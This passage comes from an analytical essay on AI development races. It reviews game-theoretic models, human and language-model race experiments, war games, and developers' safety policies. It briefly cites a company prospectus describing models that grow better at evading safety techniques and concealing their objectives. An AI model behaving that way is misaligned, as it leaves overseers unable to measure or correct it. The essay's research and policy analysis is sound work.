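Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets κ to the value that makes them choose that share. The 8.3% threshold therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for three developers to race that fast despite that much danger, but it is not independent evidence that competition is strong.

The 69 months and the 6% are results of the model, but they depend on the same inputs. A common rule that leaves 0.06% of computing power for capability research is nearly a complete halt. That share still produces progress because total computing power doubles every six months. For the same reason, halving the share from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only four months, from 18 to 22.

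The developers accept such a long wait because it costs them only 3% a year. The model leaves out what customers lose when better AI arrives later, and it includes no foreign rivals who might catch up. When Gan limits the delay caused by the rule to 12 months, the best result is a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe. That is still much lower than 75%, and it is probably a better guide to what a real rule could do than the result without the limit.

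Gan then calculates how much of the gap between 75% and 6% comes from the contest. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaging the two results attributes 65% of the gap to the contest.

Neither order is the correct one, because the two forces multiply each other. The threshold for three developers can also be written as

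3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%,

where 2.5% is one developer's gain from improving its odds. The 3 is there because each developer counts only a third of the danger, and it triples the weight of the prize as well as the cost of waiting. Anyone who quotes the 91% figure alone makes the prize look more important than the model shows it to be.

The results also change with the starting risk. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed and recalculates κ so that developers still race at the same pace. The threshold for three developers is then only 1.7% a month. A common rule cuts the risk to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest accounts for 69% of that reduction if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, or 44% on average, so the hazard externality now matters slightly more than the contest.

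If the starting risk is below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed pace with any value of κ, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would make developers go faster. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are between 5% and 10%, although those surveys did not ask about a race at full speed. If the risk is that low, those two factors are enough to explain why developers hurry, even without a commercial prize.

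### The number of developers

Adding a developer raises the threshold in Gan's model because each developer has one more rival to take the prize from and counts a smaller share of the danger. This assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. Gan also tries assuming instead that each developer brings its own fixed amount of danger. The thresholds are then about 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three and 8.0% for four, so a fourth developer makes each of the others slightly less hasty. Total risk still rises with each added developer in Gan's calculations, which run from one developer to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

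*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Each new company in the model brings its own computers, but the risk rises with the number of companies even if the industry's total resources stay the same, because a larger share of that total goes to speed.

They also find that a company can expect to benefit from building AGI only when the number of companies is below a critical level, and that above this level companies race even though the expected value of building AGI is negative. Dziuda explained in an account from the university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

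Suppose, for example, that AGI is worth 10 to the company that builds it, every company loses 20 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Building AGI then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a company with no rivals would not build it. But if three others are already racing to build it, a company that stays out still faces the risk of catastrophe and expects −8. If it joins them with an equal chance of winning, and its entry leaves the danger unchanged, it expects 6/4 − 8 = −6.5. It therefore does better by joining, and the same reasoning applies to the other three.

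Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make the outcome safer if the number of companies is below the critical number, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but it makes the outcome more dangerous if the number is above it. A limit on computing power could therefore make the outcome more dangerous in an industry with few companies.

In these models and in *Racing to the Precipice*, competition leads developers to take more risk, for somewhat different reasons. Experimental support is weaker. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play a race game in groups of up to five and found that unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size. The game tests only part of the theory, though, because a setback hurts only the player that took the risks.

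### Does safety cost speed?

Some safety work takes time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company which delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. But safety work may not always put a company at a competitive disadvantage. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

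*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. It makes an exception for rare catastrophes, citing a growing number of stories about leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. This exception seems right, because customers soon notice an unreliable model but can't easily tell whether a developer has reduced a small chance of disaster.

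Safety research can also speed up capability research by accident. AI Futures Project thinks that most research is probably a mixture of the two. In one of its projections, it assumes that using 25% of a company's computing power for safety advances capabilities as much as using another 5% for capability research. On that assumption, the developer gets back a fifth of the capability progress it gave up, so *Racing to the Precipice* overstates the trade-off between safety and capabilities by treating it as one-for-one, although some trade-off remains.

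In Gan's model, safety slows developers down mainly because learning takes time. Delay is useful only if developers learn from it, because a dangerous AI model creates risk every month it is in use, in addition to the risk of training its successor. If developers learned nothing from safety research, going slower would only prolong everyone's exposure to danger. Racing developers would not slow down at all, and a common rule would not make them.

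Better safety research doesn't remove the pressure either, because developers use part of the extra safety to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed. But racing developers put 61% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%, so the risk falls only to 66%.

### Does arriving first pay?

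Competition may make developers take more risk because moving early has advantages. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's (2026) *AI Safety and Competition*, an early developer benefits from data about how people use its product, and can use its best model to help build the next one. Customers who have fitted an AI system into their work may also find it costly to change supplier.

The paper's model shows how large such an advantage must be to make developers take more risk. Two companies can each release a new AI system now, or test it first and release it later. Each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns its owner 1 in each period if it has no competitor, and an unsafe one costs its owner 4.5. Releasing now has an expected value of (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 4.5) = −0.1 in the first period, so if testing is perfectly reliable, the companies would earn the most in total if both waited.

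Now suppose one company considers releasing early while the other waits. If both systems turn out to be safe, the early company keeps 70% of the market in the second period instead of half. The two systems have similar designs, so there is a 72% chance that both are safe. The early company's expected gain is 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.144, which is more than the 0.1 it loses by rushing, so it releases early. If customers were somewhat less loyal and it could keep only 60% of the market, the gain would be 0.072 and both companies would wait.

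The same paper describes a case where companies are too slow. When testing reveals little and the two systems are very similar, each company would prefer its rival to go first and find out whether the technology is safe.

Gan's results are just as sensitive to this premise. If a head start were half as useful, three developers would spend 8% of their computing power on capability research, the takeoff period would last 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it were twice as useful, they would race at the maximum speed, and the chance of catastrophe would be 81%.

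The lead on the Intelligence Index changed often in 2026, which suggests that a lead in released models doesn't last. This is some evidence against a winner-takes-all market for today's products, but it is weaker evidence about the takeoff period, when the leader might use its own AI to pull away. A reader of the LessWrong post thought the incentives were less bad than the 2013 model implies, because they expected even the second-place company to capture a lot of value.

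Another reader argued that if a slightly better model brings in more money and staff every year, developers have a reason to hurry even without a final prize. The pressure would then come from the need to pay for the next round of development, and it would last as long as the competition did.

### Does a disaster hit everyone?

The risk of a disaster that would harm every company seems like a strong reason for caution. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that *Racing to the Precipice* gives every company a payoff of 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. The follower in that model holds back because overtaking the leader would make a disaster more likely.

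Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a catastrophic loss does not deter companies from deploying AGI when they would share it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe whichever of two companies deploys, and each would lose 90 if it happened. Successful deployment is worth 10 to the company that deploys first and nothing to the other. A company that deploys first expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10. If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects −18, so deploying is better by 8. If each would lose 900 instead, the payoffs are −172 and −180. Deploying is still better by 8 because a company's expected loss from the catastrophe is the same whether it or its rival deploys.

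Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which companies deploy despite an expected loss. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the expected value of deployment falls for both companies while their reasons for going first stay the same.

The loss from a catastrophe cancels out only if the danger is the same whichever company deploys. Suppose a company has to rush to deploy first, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 25%. With a loss of 90, it expects −15 if it rushes and −18 if it waits, so it rushes. Once the loss exceeds 150, waiting is better. At a loss of 900, it expects −217.5 if it rushes and −180 if it waits. A larger catastrophe therefore deters a company that believes its own haste would add to the danger, but not one that thinks its rival is at least as reckless.

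This helps explain why Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues about whether greater danger makes cooperation more stable. Their model starts before the race, when each country can still hope the other will hold back. Tan studies a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will continue. Both results can be right, and if they are, fear of a catastrophe does much more to support cooperation before a race begins than after.

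The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms from AI often fall on third parties, such as people depicted in fake sexual images. The developer may pay nothing for such harm unless a court or regulator forces it to. Models of competition in which a disaster ruins the companies themselves therefore leave out a large part of the problem. Even Gan's common rule serves only the developers' joint interest, and would probably still let them move too fast for a public that has more to lose.

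A cost that falls only on the company responsible does not cancel out. In the first version of the example above, where the chance of catastrophe is 20% either way, a penalty of more than 40 for whichever company caused the catastrophe would make waiting the better choice. Tan recommends this kind of liability, but accepts that nobody could collect the money after an existential disaster. It could still deter a company that thought a smaller, more survivable accident was also possible.

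## When does competition restrain developers?

In most models of a reckless race, each developer chooses its speed or its level of safety once. Gan, for example, fixes each developer's share of computing power for the whole takeoff period, so nobody can respond to a rival. Real companies watch one another for years and can change speed at any time, so each may hold back because it expects its rival to match any increase. Customers, courts and insurers may also make carelessness expensive.

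### A race that either side can restart

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A year at full speed adds one unit of capability. The safety threshold, which is the highest capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a steady speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading company's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

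Until then, a company with capability A and a rival at capability B earns

e^(αA − βB).

Here α measures how much a company's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers that profit. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when both advance.

Suppose g is 0.5, α is 0.30 and β is 0.20. If both companies race, their profits grow by 10% a year (0.30 − 0.20). If both pace themselves, moving exactly as fast as the threshold, they advance at half speed and their profits grow by 5% a year. Racing brings five percentage points of extra growth, in exchange for a yearly risk of losing everything. If that risk, the hazard λ, is the same at any distance above the threshold, joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when

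λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.10 = 5% a year.

The table shows what each path is worth to a company, as a multiple of its current annual profit, with a discount rate of 15% a year.

| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | Only racing |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | Only pacing |

At a hazard of 10%, both companies would be better off pacing, but racing is still an equilibrium. If one company always races and the other slows down alone, the racer moves ahead and the slower company gives up profit without reducing the danger. Even a company with a small lead, whose own speed does determine the danger, has too little reason to slow down. Dropping to the threshold's speed would cost it (1 − g)α, or 15% a year in profit growth, to avoid a 10% hazard. A leader whose rival keeps racing gains from slowing down only if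 the hazard is above 15%.

Between 5% and 15%, the companies' situation is much like the stag hunt described earlier. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, seems to see his own situation this way. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh's companion paper, reports that in January 2026 an interviewer asked him whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so".

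### How the threat works

A simple rule can sustain pacing in this middle range. Each company keeps to the threshold as long as the other does, and races forever if the other ever breaks away. At a 10% hazard, a company's business is worth 10 under pacing. Breaking away would raise that to 20 if the rival never responded, but lower it to 6.7 if the rival responded at once. The threat to race forever is credible because neither company can gain by slowing down alone once the race has resumed.

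If the risk is below 5%, the threat doesn't restrain the companies because they prefer to race. Above 15%, the threat is unnecessary because even a lead that no rival responded to would not be worth the risk.

The threat does not guarantee the safest outcome it could support. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with these numbers and a 10% hazard, another equilibrium gives both companies a higher payoff than pacing does. In that equilibrium, the companies take turns developing past the safety threshold.

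Restraint also has to begin early. If both companies are already above the threshold, a pause leaves them exposed to danger from their existing systems until safety catches up. At a 10% hazard, two evenly matched companies prefer to pause only if safety can catch up within about 3.2 years. At 6%, the limit is about 11 months. If safety would take longer than that, the wait isn't worth it to them and they keep racing, even though they would have chosen to pace had they started at the threshold.

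### Hidden progress

A threat to respond is weaker if the response comes late. In another version of the model, a company's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until it deploys the system. A company can then race in secret while its rival keeps to the threshold. If its progress stays hidden for one year, it gains a lead of half a year's full-speed progress before the rival notices. It keeps that lead in the race that follows, and so earns about 11% more profit than in an open race between equals.

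The longest lag that pacing can survive depends on the hazard. With the numbers above, it is about six months at a hazard of 5.5%, one year at 6% and 5.75 years at 10%. Above 15%, pacing can survive any lag. Delays of a few months between finishing a model and releasing it would therefore undermine restraint only near the bottom of the middle range. But if every rate in the example were ten times as high, as it might be once AI does most of the research, these limits would be a tenth as long, and the one-year limit would fall to about five weeks.

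The model assumes that a hidden system brings in no money and creates no danger until its release. However, Anthropic's prospectus for its planned stock market listing warns that misaligned behaviour inside the company could compromise research and the training of future models, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). This suggests that a hidden system could be dangerous before its release, which would make cheating less attractive than the model implies. But cheating would be more attractive if the hidden system also sped up the cheater's research. It is unclear which effect is larger.

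Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic seems willing to do this alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators but will not hold back capabilities unless the whole industry does. This position is reasonable for a company in the middle range, but a company that simply preferred to race could also take it.

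Quick detection has a drawback if stopping is permanent, as it is in *Racing to Ruin*. A company that has shut down its research cannot threaten to restart it, so each company prefers to stop only after confirming that its rival has. When detection is very slow, stopping first is so unattractive that both may race until disaster. Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, but it also reduces the downside of waiting for the rival to stop. If each company also suspects that its rival might never stop, somewhat faster detection can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, while much faster detection restores it.

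### Two companies, a known risk and a steady threshold

The pacing model has only two companies. With more, each must rely on several others. If a company has four rivals and each is independently 95% likely to keep to the threshold, the chance that all four do is 81%. *Racing to Ruin* notes that one of its results, a limit on how far companies race when they can see each other stop, extends to any number of companies. But this result assumes perfect monitoring, which becomes harder as the number of companies grows.

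A single company's caution may have more influence than the pacing model suggests. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, companies hurry partly because their rivals do. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, the others slow down too. But a company that can quietly reverse its policy next year will find it hard to make such a commitment convincing.

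In the pacing model, both companies also know the hazard and agree on it. In reality, nobody knows it, and the yearly figure depends on how the total risk is spread over time. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Spread evenly over ten years, that is a hazard of about 1% to 3% a year, a level at which only racing can last. Concentrated in 18 months, it is 7% to 19% a year, which would put the companies in the middle range or above it. This comparison is rough, because faster progress would probably also make profits grow faster, which would raise the cutoffs. Still, two executives who agreed on the total risk but expected it over different periods could disagree about whether restraint was in their interest.

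The hazard in the model covers only disasters that would put the companies out of business. Suppose the public faces a 10% hazard each year, but only 40% of those disasters would end the companies' profits. The companies' own hazard is then 4%, so they race. If they gave some weight to the public's losses, restraint would be easier to sustain.

The assumption that safety advances at its own pace is perhaps the least realistic. In the model, speeding up safety research by raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%, so only pacing would remain at a 10% hazard. Companies could then advance quickly without getting ahead of the threshold, and would gain less by racing past it. Gan's model gives less reason for hope, because developers in it use part of any safety improvement to go faster.

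But much of the work that raises the threshold happens inside the companies. If safety researchers need new models to study, pacing could slow them down. If their progress fell from 0.5 to 0.2 as a result, joint pacing would beat racing only above a hazard of 8%. Racing companies, however, may take computers and staff away from safety work. The threshold would then fall further behind during a race, which would make pacing look better by comparison but make any race that happened more dangerous.

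### How the market can reward safety

A developer may also be careful because carelessness would lose it money, whatever its rivals do. Suppose a bank uses a model that makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 tasks, and each mistake costs $500. The mistakes cost the bank an average of 50 cents per task, so it should be willing to pay up to 25 cents more per task for a model that makes half as many. If several developers sell similar models, the bank can switch to another, so a careless developer is more likely to lose its business than a monopolist would be.

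Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic found "synergies" between safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability". In an information sheet, Anthropic presents its safety research to business customers as a way to keep AI a reliable tool.

Liability and insurance can also restrain developers. A developer that has to compensate victims will spend money to avoid accidents, and an insurer can base the developer's premium on its safety record. If better testing cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million claim from 2% to 1%, it saves the insurer $1 million a year on average. An insurer that can verify the testing could pass on some of the saving as a lower premium, so the developer would benefit even in years without an accident.

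*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies these incentives in a supply chain. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. Accidents like bad legal advice cost the agencies money, and both they and the provider can pay for extra safety training. The provider invests first, then negotiates its fees. The agencies make their own safety investments and then compete for customers.

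Tsoy finds that the competing businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand at its rivals' expense. That is profitable for the business, but much of its gain is the others' loss. The size of the effect depends on a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where m is the number of businesses and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. This factor is how much more a cost reduction matters to one business than to the industry as a whole. With γ at 0.5, it is 1.33 for two businesses and 2.33 for five. If accident costs halve whenever the amount of safety training doubles, two businesses would each choose 15% more safety training than is best for the industry, and five would choose 53% more.

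However, adding competitors doesn't necessarily make each product safer. In the same example, each of the five businesses chooses 17% less safety training than each of the two, because each is smaller and less profitable and so has less to protect. The businesses overspend only relative to the amount that would maximise their joint profit, and that amount falls even faster as competitors enter.

The provider is in a position more like a frontier developer's, and it may spend too little on safety. Its safety work benefits every customer, but it has to bargain with each of them for a share of the gain. Suppose it has half the bargaining power and charges by subscription, and that quadrupling its safety training doubles the benefit to customers. As long as the businesses also pay for some training of their own, the provider does only a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the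 industry.

Tsoy's main model has only one provider and excludes catastrophic risks. It provides good evidence that competition among AI users can encourage them to prevent ordinary accidents, but little evidence about whether competition between OpenAI and Anthropic makes either company safer.

### Can buyers see safety?

Suppose buyers would pay 5 more for a model they knew to be safe, and making it safe costs the developer 2. If buyers can tell whether a model is safe, the developer gains 3 by making it safe. If they can't, a careless developer gets the same price as a careful one and saves 2. Buyers who understand this will stop paying extra for promises of safety, so even a developer that wanted the premium loses that reason to make its model safe.

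Buyers can find common faults by trying the product, but rare ones are much harder to find. A bank that runs 1,000 trials without a failure can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At a million tasks a day, that could still mean almost 3,000 failures daily. A catastrophe might happen once or never, so no customer can run enough trials to find out whether one model is less likely than another to help cause one.

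Outside graders can help, but they depend partly on what companies tell them. For its safety index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) invited companies to complete a 34-question survey, and its expert reviewers considered the answers. Developers may not know how safe their own models are. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes models getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company warns that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

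Reputation rewards developers for the kinds of safety that customers experience themselves. A developer whose model deletes a client's files will hear about it within hours. A developer that skips testing whether its model can help make biological weapons may never suffer any consequences, and customers could easily assume it was careful when it was only lucky.

### Will buyers pay to protect other people?

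Even perfectly informed buyers may not want to pay for safety that mostly benefits other people. For example, a safeguard that makes it harder to use a model to build a weapon might cost each of a million customers $2 a year in interrupted work. If it prevents an average of $50 million a year in harm, it is clearly worth the total cost of $2 million. But if that harm would be spread evenly over 350 million people, each customer gets only about 14 cents of protection for $2 of inconvenience, and would rather buy from a developer without the safeguard.

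Some of this pressure is visible in how the companies sell their models. In September, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic advertised that its new models would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, Axios reported. A more accurate filter can interrupt users less often and still stop the same attacks, because it raises fewer false alarms. But customers notice the false alarms and can't see the attacks, so they reward a weaker filter much as they would a more accurate one.

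Customers also care about price. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), one chief executive called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". A developer that spends heavily on safeguards for the public has to recover the money from customers who are already looking for cheaper models.

A developer can lose business, even from a very large customer, over limits that protect people who aren't party to the sale. According to Nolan, President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The prospectus warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. The conflict was political as well as commercial, so it may not be typical.

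Liability could correct the problem by making the developer pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the developer can afford. Insurance raises that limit only if insurers will sell enough of it. Anthropic's prospectus says that any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Investors care about harm to outsiders mainly when it costs the company money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is unsurprising, since a prospectus exists to inform investors, but it is also a reason not to expect the stock market to price in risks to the public.

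Companies sometimes slow their work to improve security. Anthropic delayed training a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Such a delay is a serious disadvantage in a close race. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to protect its own model, as well as a public one. A month's delay to prevent harm that would fall only on others would be stronger evidence that a developer will restrain itself for their sake.

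### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that a careful developer can start a "race to the top". It hopes that competing at the frontier with strong safety practices will put pressure on other developers to match those practices. The argument depends on the belief that developers' choices heavily affect the size of the risk, a view Amodei (2026) repeats in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Employees, journalists and regulators can also ask why one company does something that another does not, so the argument doesn't require customers to pay for every safeguard.

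There is some evidence that developers imitate each other's safety policies. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within the next nine months. Governments were asking for such policies at the same time, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic influenced the other two companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence of their long-term effectiveness. A developer also gives up much less by publishing a policy than by delaying a model because of it.

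Critics doubt that Anthropic has acted as its own argument requires. An EA Forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and that it then released models it described as the best available. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in automating AI research. If so, Anthropic believes it must keep up with them on capabilities while it tries to lead a race on safety.

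A race to the top has to make up for the pressure that another strong competitor adds. In Gan's main example, going from two developers to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. To bring it back to 53%, the third developer's influence would have to cut the whole industry's cumulative hazard by about 46%. This figure is as uncertain as Gan's model, and it assumes that nobody else would have taken the third place. If a less careful company would have taken it, Anthropic's presence could reduce the risk even with much less influence on its rivals.

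## How do people and companies behave under competitive pressure?

In theory, developers have reasons both to cut corners and to hold back. In experiments, people tend to take risks after a rival does, but the size of the risk has little effect on their choices. Leading companies have made some of their safety promises depend on what their rivals do, but companies have also paused work or given up capabilities during a close race.

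### A race for a £2 prize

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* directly tests how people behave under competitive pressure. The researchers recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one rival. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, worth 1 step of progress, and unsafe development, worth 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds.

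Each round, players earned 1 each if both chose the safe option and 2 each if both chose the unsafe one. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which the players split if they tied. However, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

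In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who both stay safe tie and earn 59 each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins by half a step and has a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected payoff of about 99. If both choose the unsafe option every time, they also tie, but their expected payoff is only about 7 each.

Players did not play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. From the second round on, both groups chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 64% in the 10% group, but the researchers added that group later and its members differed in other ways. For example, 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The size of the risk has no clear effect after adjusting for such differences and for how each race unfolded.

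The opponent's last move mattered more. In one of the study's statistical models, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one. A player who chose the unsafe option half the time after a safe move would choose it about 70% of the time after an unsafe one.

In another of their models, which allows some pairs of players to be more reckless than others throughout, the odds rise by only about a third if the player's own last move was safe, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance. But this smaller figure may leave out some real influence, because the experimenters paired players at random, and two players who were both unusually reckless may well have encouraged each other over several rounds.

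The paper's evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weak, despite its title. In the most favorable version of the analysis, being a full step behind raises the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, for example from a 50% chance to 57%. This effect applies only when both players have just played safe, and it barely reaches statistical significance (p = 0.048). It is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. After an unsafe move of their own, players who are ahead are more likely to take another risk than players who are behind.

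People also behaved less strategically than the theory predicts. Pham and colleagues built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. Its main version predicts unsafe play 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60%, and 2% at 90%. People's rate of unsafe play changed much less with risk, and to match it the researchers had to assume that success hardly affects which strategies spread. In the best-fitting version, a player who compares their strategy with one whose payoff is 10 higher switches to it 52.5% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

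The experiment offered a prize of only £2, so it is evidence that risk-taking can be contagious when little is at stake. It doesn't test whether people would endanger everyone else to win.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues tested seven language models on the two-player game. The table shows how often people and five of the models chose the unsafe option. The human figures exclude the first round.

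| Maximum risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two models were more cautious than people on average. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the unsafe option 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 chose it almost every time when the risk was 10% and almost never when the risk was 90%.

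Players with similar averages can behave very differently. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of 54% was the closest to the human rate, but its opponent's last move did little to predict its next one, whereas for people that was by far the best predictor. People also varied much more. When the researchers sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play, people appeared in every pattern, while Claude Opus 5 appeared in only two.

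The models' choices depended heavily on the instructions. Telling a model that a bold executive ran its company, instead of a very cautious one, raised its rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The human players chose among gambles before the race, but how much risk they took there was almost unrelated to how they raced.

It's also unclear how well such models understand the game. In a comprehension test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't one of the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. The larger models may do better, but we can't tell from their moves alone whether they understood the stakes.

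In races with three players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16% of the time, compared with 27% with four players and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. But adding players also changed the payoffs. If everyone played safe, each player earned 0.33 per round with three players, earned nothing with four, and lost 0.2 with five. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more players from the effect of lower payoffs.

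GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the researchers gave it the boldest executives, the pattern reversed, to 50% when last and 63% when leading. This could be because unsafe moves put a player in the lead, rather than because leading makes a player bolder. GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same way in every position.

### War games

War games give players a richer situation than experiments do, but under much less controlled conditions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants had to recommend a course of action to the US president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company said it had reached AGI and asked for government support.

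Participants who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Many participants also favoured investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations.

This fits the theoretical result that developers hurry more when being first brings a larger advantage. But the exercise didn't assign these beliefs at random, so people who already favoured confrontation may have found a lasting advantage more plausible. China's decision to start a race was also scripted, so participants could choose only how to respond. RAND didn't report in its summary how many of the six groups chose to race.

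*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which participants simulate an AI race between the United States and China and between companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Players can test how governments and companies affect each other, which they could not do in a two-player game. But a game about a race makes racing an obvious thing to try, so even an exact count of how often players raced would be a poor guide to how often real rivals would.

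### What companies promise to do if rivals are less careful

OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI added this provision in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

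Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it came out. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because if criminals can already use one unprotected model, removing the safeguards from a second may add little danger. Each company in turn could use this reasoning to justify removing its own safeguards.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a firmer limit. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival's rate 3. OpenAI could drop to 4, but not to 2. If two companies had the same clause, neither could set its safeguards below the other's, but both could lower them almost to the level of a careless third company.

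OpenAI may change or remove the clause. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, the company was rewriting it because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

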